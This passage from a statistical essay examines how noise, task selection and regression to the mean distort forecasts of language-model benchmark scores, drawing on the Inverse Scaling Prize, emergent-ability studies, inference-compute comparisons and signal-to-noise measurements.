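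In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. He had GPT-4 scores for only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the trend on ARC-Challenge, fell below it on WinoGrande and DROP, and matched it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Its average was again on trend. For PaLM 2 he had to rely on a press leak for the model's size and training data. Its average was slightly above or slightly below the trend, depending on how he read the leak.

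It is hard to tell how impressive these averages are. Finnveden pointed out that two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the GPT-3 trend, so a result on the trend could be considered disappointing. An error in estimating a model's loss also shifts the model horizontally on every benchmark's curve, and adding more benchmarks doesn't remove that error.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

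Averaging does remove noise that is independent between tasks. If m tasks each have a noise variance of σ², the standard deviation of the noise in their average is

σ/√m

With 58 tasks of 100 four-option questions each, departures from trend that have a standard deviation of 10.6 points on one task have a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the average. Chance is therefore unlikely to push the average far from its trend, even if many of the tasks are far from theirs.

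This is less impressive if tasks share noise, for example because a model happens to be poor at arithmetic or prefers an answer letter that is often wrong. If the noise in any two tasks has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average surprise rises from 1.4 to 3.6 points, and using more tasks would hardly reduce it. Gwern's complaint about having one case instead of 62 also applies to averages, because PaLM's straight line is based on three models.

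Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index, weights benchmarks less arbitrarily. It fits a separate curve to each benchmark, so a benchmark's influence depends partly on how well it separates models of similar ability. The choice of benchmarks still matters, and a smooth trend in the index doesn't imply smooth progress on any one benchmark.

### Shrinking a task's forecast towards the average

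A forecaster who needs the score on one task can still use the average. The forecast starts with the average gain expected at the next step, then adds part of the difference between the task's last gain and the average last gain:

forecast gain = average next gain + b × (task's last gain − average last gain)

With b = 1 and steps of equal length, this is a straight line through the task's own scores, provided that the average also keeps rising in a straight line. With b = 0, every task gets the average gain. If the true gains have variance τ² at both steps and persistence ρ, the value of b that gives the smallest squared error is the expected correlation between successive gains:

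b = (ρτ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

Correlations near zero therefore have a simple practical use, since they mean that a forecaster should give every task about the average gain.

The formula b = τ²/(τ² + 2σ²) is right for estimating the true gain a task has just made. A common mistake is to use it to predict the next observed gain. It is too high for that because the two gains share the middle score. When τ equals σ and persistence is perfect, meaning each task's true rate of improvement is completely stable, the formula gives 0.33. The correct value is 0, so a task's last gain is useless for predicting its next one.

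The table compares the typical errors of the three forecasts, using σ = 4.3 points and assuming the forecaster knows the average next gain.

| τ²/σ² | ρ | Straight line | Average gain | Best value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 points | 7.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10.6 points | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13.7 points | 10.6 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 1 | 10.6 points | 10.6 points | 9.2 points |
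| 10 | 0.5 | 17.3 points | 15.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10.6 points | 15.0 points | 9.9 points |

The straight line predicts better than the average gain only if τ²(2ρ − 1) is greater than 4σ². With perfect persistence (ρ = 1), the true gains would need a standard deviation of at least 8.7 points across tasks. With ρ at 0.5 or below, the line never predicts better, however many questions the tasks have. The line is therefore a poor standard for deciding which scores are surprising, unless there is already good evidence that differences between tasks' gains persist from one increase in model size to the next.

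The formula ignores floors and ceilings. Forecasting in log-odds, or letting b depend on the middle score, would avoid the worst errors.

### Recent forecasts from small models

Researchers have since tried to get better information from small models. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, studied models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters at regular points during training. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was very noisy and tended to fall as training continued, while the larger models improved steadily. Extending the small model's trend would have predicted that larger models would get worse.

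A smoother measure replaced the small model's accuracy. A much stronger model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the small model is scored on the probability it gives to each token of that text, with more weight on tokens the stronger model was confident about. This gives partial credit to a small model that is getting closer to the right reasoning but still gets the answer wrong.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the new measure in the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models with a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The small model's accuracy was among the worst predictors. But Koh and colleagues fitted the relation using the large model's own scores at other points in its training, so the test was easier than predicting the scores of a model that nobody has trained yet. They also applied a fitted relation to a second training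 dataset, which is closer to a real forecast, but they tested only one new dataset and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more pessimistic about single tasks. They cite a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They found the loss much easier to predict, even from models of 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no trend when they tried 4 settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256.

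Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A small model's score can therefore be low just because nobody found the right settings, and a line drawn through it will be too steep.

Even a well-measured trend becomes unreliable far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but drifted far apart when extended. A straight line through two task scores also becomes less reliable the further it goes. The gap between the actual and predicted scores has a noise variance of 6σ² one step ahead and 14σ² two steps ahead. On 100 four-option questions, the gap's standard deviation rises from 10.6 to 16.2 points.

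### Evidence that some jumps are real

Sudden improvement may still be real. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks in BIG-bench and 51 in MMLU on which small models score at chance and large ones score well above it. Noise can't explain most of these. Gopher's MMLU average was 30 points higher than the 7.1-billion-parameter model's, which is far too large a gap to be luck across 57 tasks. However, the definition of an emergent ability doesn't require sudden improvement, so a task on which scores rise steadily from chance over a hundredfold increase in model size can also qualify.

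Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that the improvement was not smooth. In several model families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, scores on multi-step arithmetic and college-level exams stayed at chance until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. On a test of word meanings in context, the threshold was about 10²⁴. A single mid-sized model that scored low by bad luck can't produce this pattern in several families. However, a four-option test can hide slow progress near chance, and a gradual rise can look abrupt when the models are far apart in size.

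Checkpoints taken during training fill in some of the gaps. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed 74 BIG-bench tasks and selected 12 that improved gradually and 6 that improved suddenly. Accuracy on the 6 rose sharply once the model's perplexity, a measure of its error at predicting text, fell below 8. Selecting tasks by how they improved probably exaggerated the contrast. But in the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models, the difference in perplexity between right and wrong answers also began to widen at that point, which is harder to attribute to a few lucky answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* used checkpoints from models of three sizes and likewise found clear tipping points on the three BIG-bench tasks it kept.

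Some sceptics argue that the scoring method creates the jumps. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an arithmetic answer right, and its errors on the digits are independent. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, and the last figure is 28 points above the straight line through the first two. This fits the finding, described in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, that breakthroughs in BIG-bench were typical of tasks with several steps or brittle scoring, while tasks that rely on knowledge improved gradually. Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that better scoring removes some, but not all, of the irregularity. A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice, since a user who needs a correct sum gets little benefit from four correct digits.

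*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) plots the BIG-bench tasks with the highest and lowest R² between predicted and actual scores. A low R² could mean that performance on a task really jumps or that the task has too few questions. Only more questions or more training runs would distinguish the two.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes a limit on forecasting that would remain even with perfect measurements. It models performance as a series of straight segments on logarithmic scales, joined by bends called breaks. A gradual break begins to affect the curve early, so a forecaster may detect it from smaller models. Reducing noise helps here because the early signs are small and easily missed. A sharp break has almost no effect on the curve until models approach the size at which it occurs, so two tasks with identical scores up to that size could then diverge.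 To predict a sharp break, the forecaster needs scores from models close to the break or beyond it.

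## Tasks chosen because models did badly on them

Selection can create a false trend in benchmark scores, as it did in the clinic's blood pressure readings. An analyst who collects only tasks on which larger models did worse should expect the next model to do better on them. A contest to find such tasks and a 2026 study of harder and easier tasks show how much of such a trend selection can explain.

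### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Scores usually rise as models grow, and researchers call the opposite pattern inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that offered up to $100,000 for a task that showed this pattern. Competitors submitted 99 entries over two rounds. Each entry needed at least 300 questions and a plot of scores for different sizes of GPT-3. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none met the standard for a higher prize.

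Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In Memo Trap, the model must write a version of a famous quotation with an unexpected last word. NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bad bet that happened to pay off was the right decision. Paid annotators agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked on every task, so wrong labels can't explain the results.

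Wei, Kim and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, 2023) then tested PaLM on all eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, PaLM's scores fell and then rose as model size increased, which they call U-shaped scaling. Scores rose throughout on one task, and they classed the other four as still inverse. The table shows the ten tasks scored by accuracy, all of which have two options, so chance is 50%. The last column gives the largest standard error that question sampling could produce in the difference between two models' scores, if the questions are independent.

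| Task | Questions | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Pattern | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 300 | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped | 4.1 points |
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped | 4.0 points |
| Memo Trap | 936 | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped | 2.3 points |
| Modus Tollens | 1,236 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped | 2.0 points |
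| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped | 0.8 points |
| Sig Figs | 20,897 | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped | 0.5 points |
| Repetitive Algebra | 1,000 | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Rising | 2.2 points |
| Redefine | 1,244 | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse | 2.0 points |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 1,428 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Inverse | 1.9 points |
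| Into the Unknown | 1,824 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse | 1.7 points |

### Could the declines be chance?

Choosing from 99 entries can turn noise into apparent declines. If model size made no difference to any entry and each had 300 questions, the eleven largest drops in score between two models would still average about 7 points. With 1,000 questions each, they would average about 4.

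Most of PaLM's declines are much larger than that. Between 1 and 62 billion parameters, its score fell by 24 points on Memo Trap and by 14 on Sig Figs, a task about rounding to significant figures. The 15-point fall on NeQA is less certain because that task has only 300 questions. If related questions tripled the standard error, as they did on DROP, the NeQA fall would be little more than one standard error, while the Sig Figs fall would still be more than nine standard errors.

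Bias could also come from the competitors, who could see how GPT-3 answered and might have picked questions that suited its particular weaknesses, even without meaning to. To guard against this, the organisers tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind as well. The protection was only partial, because inverse scaling on those models counted towards a prize, and first-round entrants could see results for various models before submitting again.

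PaLM is a cleaner test because the organisers received its results after the contest had ended. If the winning tasks had been selected by chance alone, PaLM should have improved on about as many as it got worse on. It did worse at 62 billion parameters than at 1 billion on ten of the eleven tasks, though by only 2 points on Hindsight Neglect. The smallest model had also trained on far less text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

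Most of the declines also appear in other model families. On Redefine, which gives familiar symbols new meanings, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. On NeQA, scores fell below chance in Gopher, GPT-3 and all the Anthropic families at about the same amount of training compute. Repetitive Algebra is the clearest exception. McKenzie and colleagues found inverse scaling on it in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, but PaLM improved steadily and two other families mostly improved or recovered. The task has 1,000 questions and the changes were large, so this looks more like a difference between families than question-sampling noise.

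Modus Tollens asks whether a logical conclusion is correct, and the right answer is always "Yes". A small shift in a model's preference for "Yes" or "No" can therefore move its score from 100% to 0%. A preference for one answer letter can similarly affect MMLU scores. The usual standard error is almost meaningless because the 1,236 questions behave more like one question. Scores flipped several times during the training of Anthropic's models. The general decline is still credible, since small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0% in every family except PaLM and GPT-4. But much of PaLM's rise from 0% to 57.7% to 76.0% could be run-to-run noise.

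### Why a reversal was likely

Bad luck on the questions can't explain most of the recoveries either. PaLM's score rose by 33 points on Sig Figs and 44 on Hindsight Neglect between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

In a broader sense, though, regression to the mean would predict these recoveries. It requires only that two measurements be imperfectly correlated, and noise is just one possible reason for that. If a task's last gain barely predicts its next one, as in Vance's comparisons, then the best forecast for a task that has just lost 15 points is roughly the average gain, and a further decline would be surprising.

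The contest also favoured tasks on which scores had not yet recovered. If scores dipped but recovered in models smaller than Gopher, the task was unlikely to win because it would not have looked like inverse scaling. The winners would include tasks on which scores would recover in models slightly larger than the largest available. This selection depends on the true shapes of the curves, so adding more questions would not remove it.

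The simple forecast was right on average. PaLM's mean score over the ten tasks rose from 40.3% at 62 billion parameters to 55.9% at 540 billion. However, the forecast would have predicted individual tasks poorly, since the changes ranged from a gain of 46 points on Repetitive Algebra to a loss of 13 on Redefine.

The number of U-shaped tasks is weaker evidence than the size of the recoveries. If four scores differ only by noise, the lowest is equally likely to come from any of the four models, so half of such tasks would have their lowest score at one of the two middle sizes and could be classed as U-shaped. Going strictly by the numbers, nine of the eleven prize tasks had their worst result at a middle size. Wei and colleagues classed three of those as inverse. On two of the three, the final gains were only 0.1 and 0.7 points, well within the noise. The third, Prompt Injection, tests whether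 a model ignores an instruction planted in a text, and it is scored by loss instead of accuracy. The loss rose from 0.3 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7, much like the partial recoveries they called U-shaped.

The largest model can still do badly on a U-shaped task. On four of the six such tasks, PaLM scored lower at 540 billion parameters than at 1 billion, though on NeQA the gap was within one standard error.

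### Distractor tasks

Regression to the mean predicts a reversal but doesn't explain the cause. Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier distractor task whose answer is wrong. On NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question as if "not" were absent. A small model can't do either task and guesses. A medium model can do only the distractor, so it picks the wrong option. A large model takes the "not" into account and answers correctly.

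Simple arithmetic shows how this produces a U. Suppose a model does the true task on a share t of two-option questions, does the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + (t − d)/2

A small model that does neither the true task nor the distractor on any question scores 50%. If it does the distractor on 40% of questions and never does the true task, its accuracy falls to 30%. If a larger model does the true task on half the questions and the distractor on 10%, accuracy rises to 70%. PaLM's score of 29.0% on NeQA implies that the share of questions on which it did the distractor was 42 percentage points higher than the share on which it did the true task. That score is about seven standard errors below chance, so guessing can't explain it.

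The simple form of this explanation fits about half of the tasks. The smallest PaLM model scored within 10 points of chance on NeQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown. But it scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction, which requires copying a sentence without fixing its mistakes. A weak model may copy accurately because it doesn't strongly predict a different wording. McKenzie and colleagues treat distractors as one of four causes, along with reliance on memorised text, imitation of human errors, and worked examples that suggest a misleading rule.

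Wei and colleagues call their division into true and distractor tasks speculative, and they did not test the distractors separately. Their prompting experiments offer some indirect support for it. If a model is doing the wrong task, one worked example should help show it the right one. Adding a randomly chosen example raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 36.7% to 47.9% on Into the Unknown and from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine. On Pattern Match Suppression, which asks the model to break an alternating sequence, the score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% with a randomly chosen example but only to 0.2% with the same example for every question, so the choice of example affects the result.

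Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more on some tasks. When the prompt included a worked example with its reasoning, the largest model scored 89.0% on NeQA and 83.4% on Into the Unknown. Every PaLM model scored at least 99% on Modus Tollens. Whether a task shows inverse scaling therefore depends on the prompt as well as the models.

This also seems to explain the larger number in an earlier version of the work, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Tay and Le, 2022), which reported that ten of the eleven tasks had turned upwards. For eight of the nine tasks listed under the second round, its scores match the final paper's results for prompts with an added example. The figure of six comes from the original prompts and is the fairer comparison with the contest.

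### GPT-4 on the prize tasks

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reversed several more of the trends. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. It did well on Into the Unknown, where even the largest PaLM model had stayed below chance.

Performance on Memo Trap did not recover with GPT-4, which scored below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the declines are only noise picked out by task selection. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed.

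GPT-4 is less useful than PaLM for deciding why the trends reversed. McKenzie and colleagues received its results on only five tasks through private correspondence, with no further details about the model, and took the Hindsight Neglect figure from OpenAI's report. They were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same family as GPT-3. A commenter on the contest post *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* noted that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 specifically to avoid these mistakes, and suggested that future contests keep half of the tasks secret. Secret tasks would also help with later models, because a high score on a famous public task may come from training on it.

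### Do newer models gain most on hard tasks?

Sorting tasks by difficulty can create the same illusion as selecting them. If an analyst calls a task hard because an old model did badly on it, some of the "hard" tasks will be ordinary ones on which that model was unlucky. A newer model will then seem to improve most on hard tasks.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how scores change when models can use more computation while answering. The researchers, working largely at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared successive generations of models rather than models of different sizes. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and ten models on 71 cybersecurity challenges. Each model attempted each task at least five times.

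They counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two of its attempts. Reliability was the share of attempts in which the model solved a task it had unlocked. They then estimated how the gain in reliability from older to newer models depended on difficulty. A negative coefficient means larger gains on harder tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Coefficient for reliability | Significant at 5% |
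|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | −1.42 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71 | −0.98 | Yes |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | −0.44 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | −0.19 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | −0.14 | No |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | +0.20 | Yes |

The coefficient of −0.98 means the gain from the oldest model to the newest was about 10 points larger on a task that the other models solved 10 points less often. McFadyen and colleagues also describe the gains on TerminalBench as concentrated on harder tasks, but that result isn't statistically significant. The FrontierMath result is based on 12 tasks. On HealthBench, gains were larger on easier tasks.

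They measured a task's difficulty separately for each model, as the median success rate of the other models on that task. This avoids the most obvious error, because an unlucky result for an old model can't also make the task look harder in the same comparison. The difficulty and reliability scores come from the same experiment but from different attempts.

A plot in the same study is less well protected, because much of the pattern it shows follows from the definitions. The tasks first unlocked by newer models tended to be harder, with difficulty based on the median over all the models. If only the newest of six models unlocked a task, the other five must each have solved it at most once, so the median must be low and the task counts as hard.

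The 100% ceiling also affects the reliability results. McFadyen and colleagues used the share of attempts solved instead of log-odds, so a uniform improvement in log-odds could appear as a larger gain on harder tasks. This seems likely to matter for the cybersecurity challenges, because the median success rate was already at its maximum on the 27 that every model unlocked.

Counting only unlocked tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose an old model has a 20% chance of solving a hard task on each of five attempts. It will unlock the task about a quarter of the time, and when it does, its average observed reliability will be 45%. If a newer model has an 80% chance, its observed reliability will be almost exactly 80%. The apparent gain is 35 points instead of 60. The study probably understates the gains on tasks that were hard for an old model, because it includes them only when that model was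 lucky.

The statistical tests also provide little evidence of how far the result would extend to other models. They account for results on the same task being related, but they cover only six or ten models, so Gwern's objection to Vance's plots applies here too.

### Correlating gains with starting scores

The problem would have been worse if McFadyen and colleagues had used the oldest model's own scores to measure difficulty. The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let x be a task's score with the old model and y its score with the new one, and suppose that both have variance s² across tasks and a correlation of c. The gain is y − x, so

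covariance of x and gain = cs² − s² = −(1 − c)s²

variance of gain = 2(1 − c)s²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = −√((1 − c)/2)

If c, the correlation between the scores, is 0.8, r is −0.32. If c is 0.5, r is −0.50, and if the scores are unrelated, r is −0.71. Lega and colleagues' random "before" and "after" scores gave a value close to −0.71. An analyst who didn't know the formula could easily read −0.32 as evidence that newer models had fixed the older ones' weaknesses.

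The formula doesn't reveal why the two scores are imperfectly correlated. If noise is the only reason, the tasks with low starting scores did not truly gain more. But if some tasks really moved up the ranking and others moved down, while the overall spread stayed the same, then the low-scoring tasks did gain more on average. For independent noise with variance σ² in the starting score,

observed covariance = covariance of true start and true gain − σ²

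Measuring difficulty with separate data removes the −σ² term if the new measurement's noise is independent. A fresh sample of questions would remove the part due to question sampling, but if the same older model answered them, the part due to its run-to-run noise would remain. Leaving the scored model out of the difficulty measurement, as McFadyen and colleagues did, removes both parts.

### Oldham's method

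Separate data are not always available. Oldham's method, a remedy from medical statistics, relates the gain to the average of the two scores instead of to the first one. The covariance is then

covariance of gain and average = (variance of y − variance of x)/2

Noise in the old score lowers the gain and raises the average, while noise in the new score raises both. If the noise has the same variance at both sizes, the two effects cancel. A positive result means the scores became more spread out, and a negative one means they moved closer together.

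For the small Gopher models, Oldham's method gives a correlation of about 0.06 across the 57 MMLU tasks. This is well within one standard error of zero, so it is little evidence that scale helped the weakest tasks most. The correlation between the score at 1.4 billion parameters and the gain to 7.1 billion, calculated from the standard deviations and correlation given earlier, is about −0.71, which would look like strong evidence that it did.

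Oldham's method can fail when the noise changes. Question-sampling noise shrinks as models approach the ceiling, so measured scores tend to move closer together even if the true differences stay the same. A ceiling also compresses the true scores, so the method can show weak tasks catching up simply because strong tasks have no room left to improve.

Oldham's method can also produce a positive correlation when starting scores don't matter. Suppose scores are measured without noise, true starting scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, and gains have the same standard deviation but are unrelated to starting scores. The ordinary correlation between start and gain is correctly zero, but Oldham's correlation is 0.45 because the gains have increased the spread of scores. The method tests whether the spread changed. If gains vary for other reasons, this is not the same as testing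 whether starting scores mattered.

Oldham's method does not correct for choosing tasks because of their scores. If an analyst keeps only tasks on which the old model scored below 30%, the starting scores will have an artificially narrow range, and the new scores will usually be more spread out. Oldham's correlation will then tend to be positive even if it would be zero on the full set of tasks.

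## Measuring the noise and removing its effect

To correct a correlation between gains for noise, an analyst needs to know how large the noise is. Most benchmark results don't include this figure, because developers usually publish one score per model and task. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured part of the noise using scores from 465 models on 30 benchmarks. That count includes 30 late checkpoints from each of four models, so there are fewer than 465 distinct models.

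### Signal and noise during training

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks let a developer test ideas on cheap small models and trust the results for expensive large ones. They define noise as the variation in a model's score over its last few checkpoints:

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores / mean of those scores

Signal is the spread of scores between models trained with similar amounts of compute:

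signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

Dividing σ by the mean allows comparisons between measures on different scales, but getting σ back in percentage points requires multiplying by the mean. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the noise for a 13-billion-parameter model was 3.7% of a score of about 36%, or 1.3 points.

The table shows some of their results for two sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models.

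| Benchmark | Noise, 1.5B | Noise, 32B | Signal/noise, 1.5B | Signal/noise, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.5% | 0.2% | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 1.2% | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| BoolQ | 2.4% | 0.6% | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 2.4% | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1% | 4.7% | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The ratio of spread to noise fell with model size on HellaSwag because the larger models' scores were close together. It rose on MBPP, where the noise at 1.5 billion parameters was larger than the spread between models. Comparing successive gains requires benchmarks that distinguish between models at all three sizes, and many do so well only at one end of the size range.

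To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful, Heineman and colleagues took models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as models with about 1 billion parameters. Guessing would match the larger models' order for half of the pairs. The 150-million-parameter models matched it for 93% of pairs on ARC-Easy but only 55% on SocialIQA, a test about social situations. Across all the benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in this match rate, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with it.

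The definition of signal was chosen from more than 20 candidates because it gave the strongest correlation, so regression to the mean probably makes the 63% figure a little too high. The effect should be small, since the next-best definition did almost as well.

Noise also correlated with forecast error. The researchers fitted scaling laws to small models, predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's score on each benchmark, and compared the error with the noise in that model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints. The noise accounted for 43% of the variation in the error. Some correlation is inevitable, because a forecast can't reliably be more accurate than the score's variation between checkpoints allows. But the researchers also divided both the error and the noise by the score, which tends to make both values high on benchmarks with low scores and could explain part of the correlation.

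The effect of averaging is stronger evidence that noise causes some of the error. Replacing each small model's final score with the average over its last five checkpoints reduced the error on GSM8K from 7.5 to 3.9 points, and errors fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. Measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, often helped more. For models of about 1 billion parameters, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. Analysts comparing successive gains could use the same measure, although a steady gain in probability doesn't guarantee a steady gain in accuracy.

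Removing noisy tasks is riskier. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved the ranking of the text collections slightly, by 2.6 points over using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suspected that low ratios indicate bad questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would give about 7, so this is weak evidence. Dropping tasks also changes the mix of tasks, which can change correlations between gains even without noise.

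### What repeated scores leave out

Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the variation between checkpoints doesn't include question-sampling noise. If the GSM8K scores came from the full test set of 1,319 questions, that noise would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, as large as the variation between checkpoints.

The gap can be much wider on short tests. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on a 30-question mathematics competition, averaged over 32 answers to each question. When the evaluation was repeated with new random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. A different set of 30 similar questions could easily have changed them by several points more. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, found a standard deviation between seeds of less than 0.5 points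 on every task it checked, but warns that this isn't a margin of error for comparing models. It describes question sampling as the main source of uncertainty.

Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than question-sampling noise, but the two studies measured different things. The VANTAGE-Bench model always chose the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness in its answers. That study's margins of error for question sampling also apply to each model's score separately, whereas Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, so much of the question-sampling noise cancelled out. A gain is also a difference between two models, so Wang's comparison is more relevant here. In an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, Wang averaged each model's answers over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the difference between the models from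 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

Nearby checkpoints come from one training run, however, and another run might score differently. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models with about 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so variation between checkpoints is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy. The correlation doesn't establish how large the run-to-run noise is, because R² would be the same if that noise were twice as large on every benchmark.

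The noise can be very large for fine-tuned models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between training methods. On the logic questions alone, the scores were 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. On these questions, the model recognised 85% of true statements as true with one seed but only 17% with another, because it answered "unknown" instead. The researchers attribute this to a change in the model's preferred answer, not in its ability. A preference for certain answer letters may have affected the small Gopher models in a similar way.

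Three runs are too few to measure σ, and one bad run produced nearly all of the variation. If bad runs are occasional, a standard deviation also describes the noise poorly, because most middle models would have almost no run-to-run noise and a few would have enough to distort many gains at once.

More questions would not remove this noise. Roughly,

σ² = p(1 − p)/n + ω²

where ω² is the variance of shifts that affect a whole task, such as a new favourite answer. If ω is 2 points and accuracy is 25%, σ is 4.8 points with 100 questions and 2.4 with 1,000, and it never falls below 2. Heineman and colleagues saw something similar on AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 machine-written questions. It had more variation between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

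### Four checks on a table of scores

An analyst who finds a correlation near zero or below it can check in four ways whether noise is responsible.

The easiest method is to correlate gains that have no model in common. With four sizes of Gopher, for example, the gain from 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters and the gain from 7.1 to 280 billion are calculated from four separate scores. No score's noise affects both gains, so independent noise can't make their correlation negative. The standard deviations and correlations given earlier for MMLU imply a correlation of about 0.10 between these gains, compared with −0.65 for the gains among the three smallest models. With 57 tasks, the standard error is 0.13, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

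A result near zero isn't good evidence against persistence either. Noise still adds to the variance of both gains, so even perfect persistence would give a correlation of only 0.33 if the true gains vary as much as the noise in a score (τ = σ). The first Gopher gain may have been almost all noise, which would make the expected correlation close to zero whatever the true gains did. The gains are also further apart in model size, and any persistence might fade over that distance.

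Score limits also remain a problem. Suppose three tasks follow the noise-free curves described earlier, with a slope of 3 and midpoints at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and four models are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Across the tasks, the correlation between the first gain and the last is −0.85, even though the two gains share no score. The task that improved first had almost reached 100% before the last step.

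If there are only three models, the analyst can randomly split each task's questions into two halves, using one to measure the gain from the small model to the middle one and the other to measure the gain from the middle model to the large one. The middle model's luck with particular questions then can't enter both gains. Both models in each gain should be scored on the same half, because if the small and large models answer all the questions, any shared luck with easy or hard questions will push the correlation between the gains up. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same half.

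Halving the questions doubles the question-sampling variance, so when τ equals σ and persistence is perfect, splitting raises the expected correlation from 0 to only 0.20. Averaging the results over many random splits makes them depend less on any one division, but noise still shrinks the correlation toward zero. Comparing the first gain across the two halves can help correct for this shrinkage. If the gain is large on the same tasks in both halves, it is probably real, and the covariance between the halves' measurements of it estimates the variance of the true gains.

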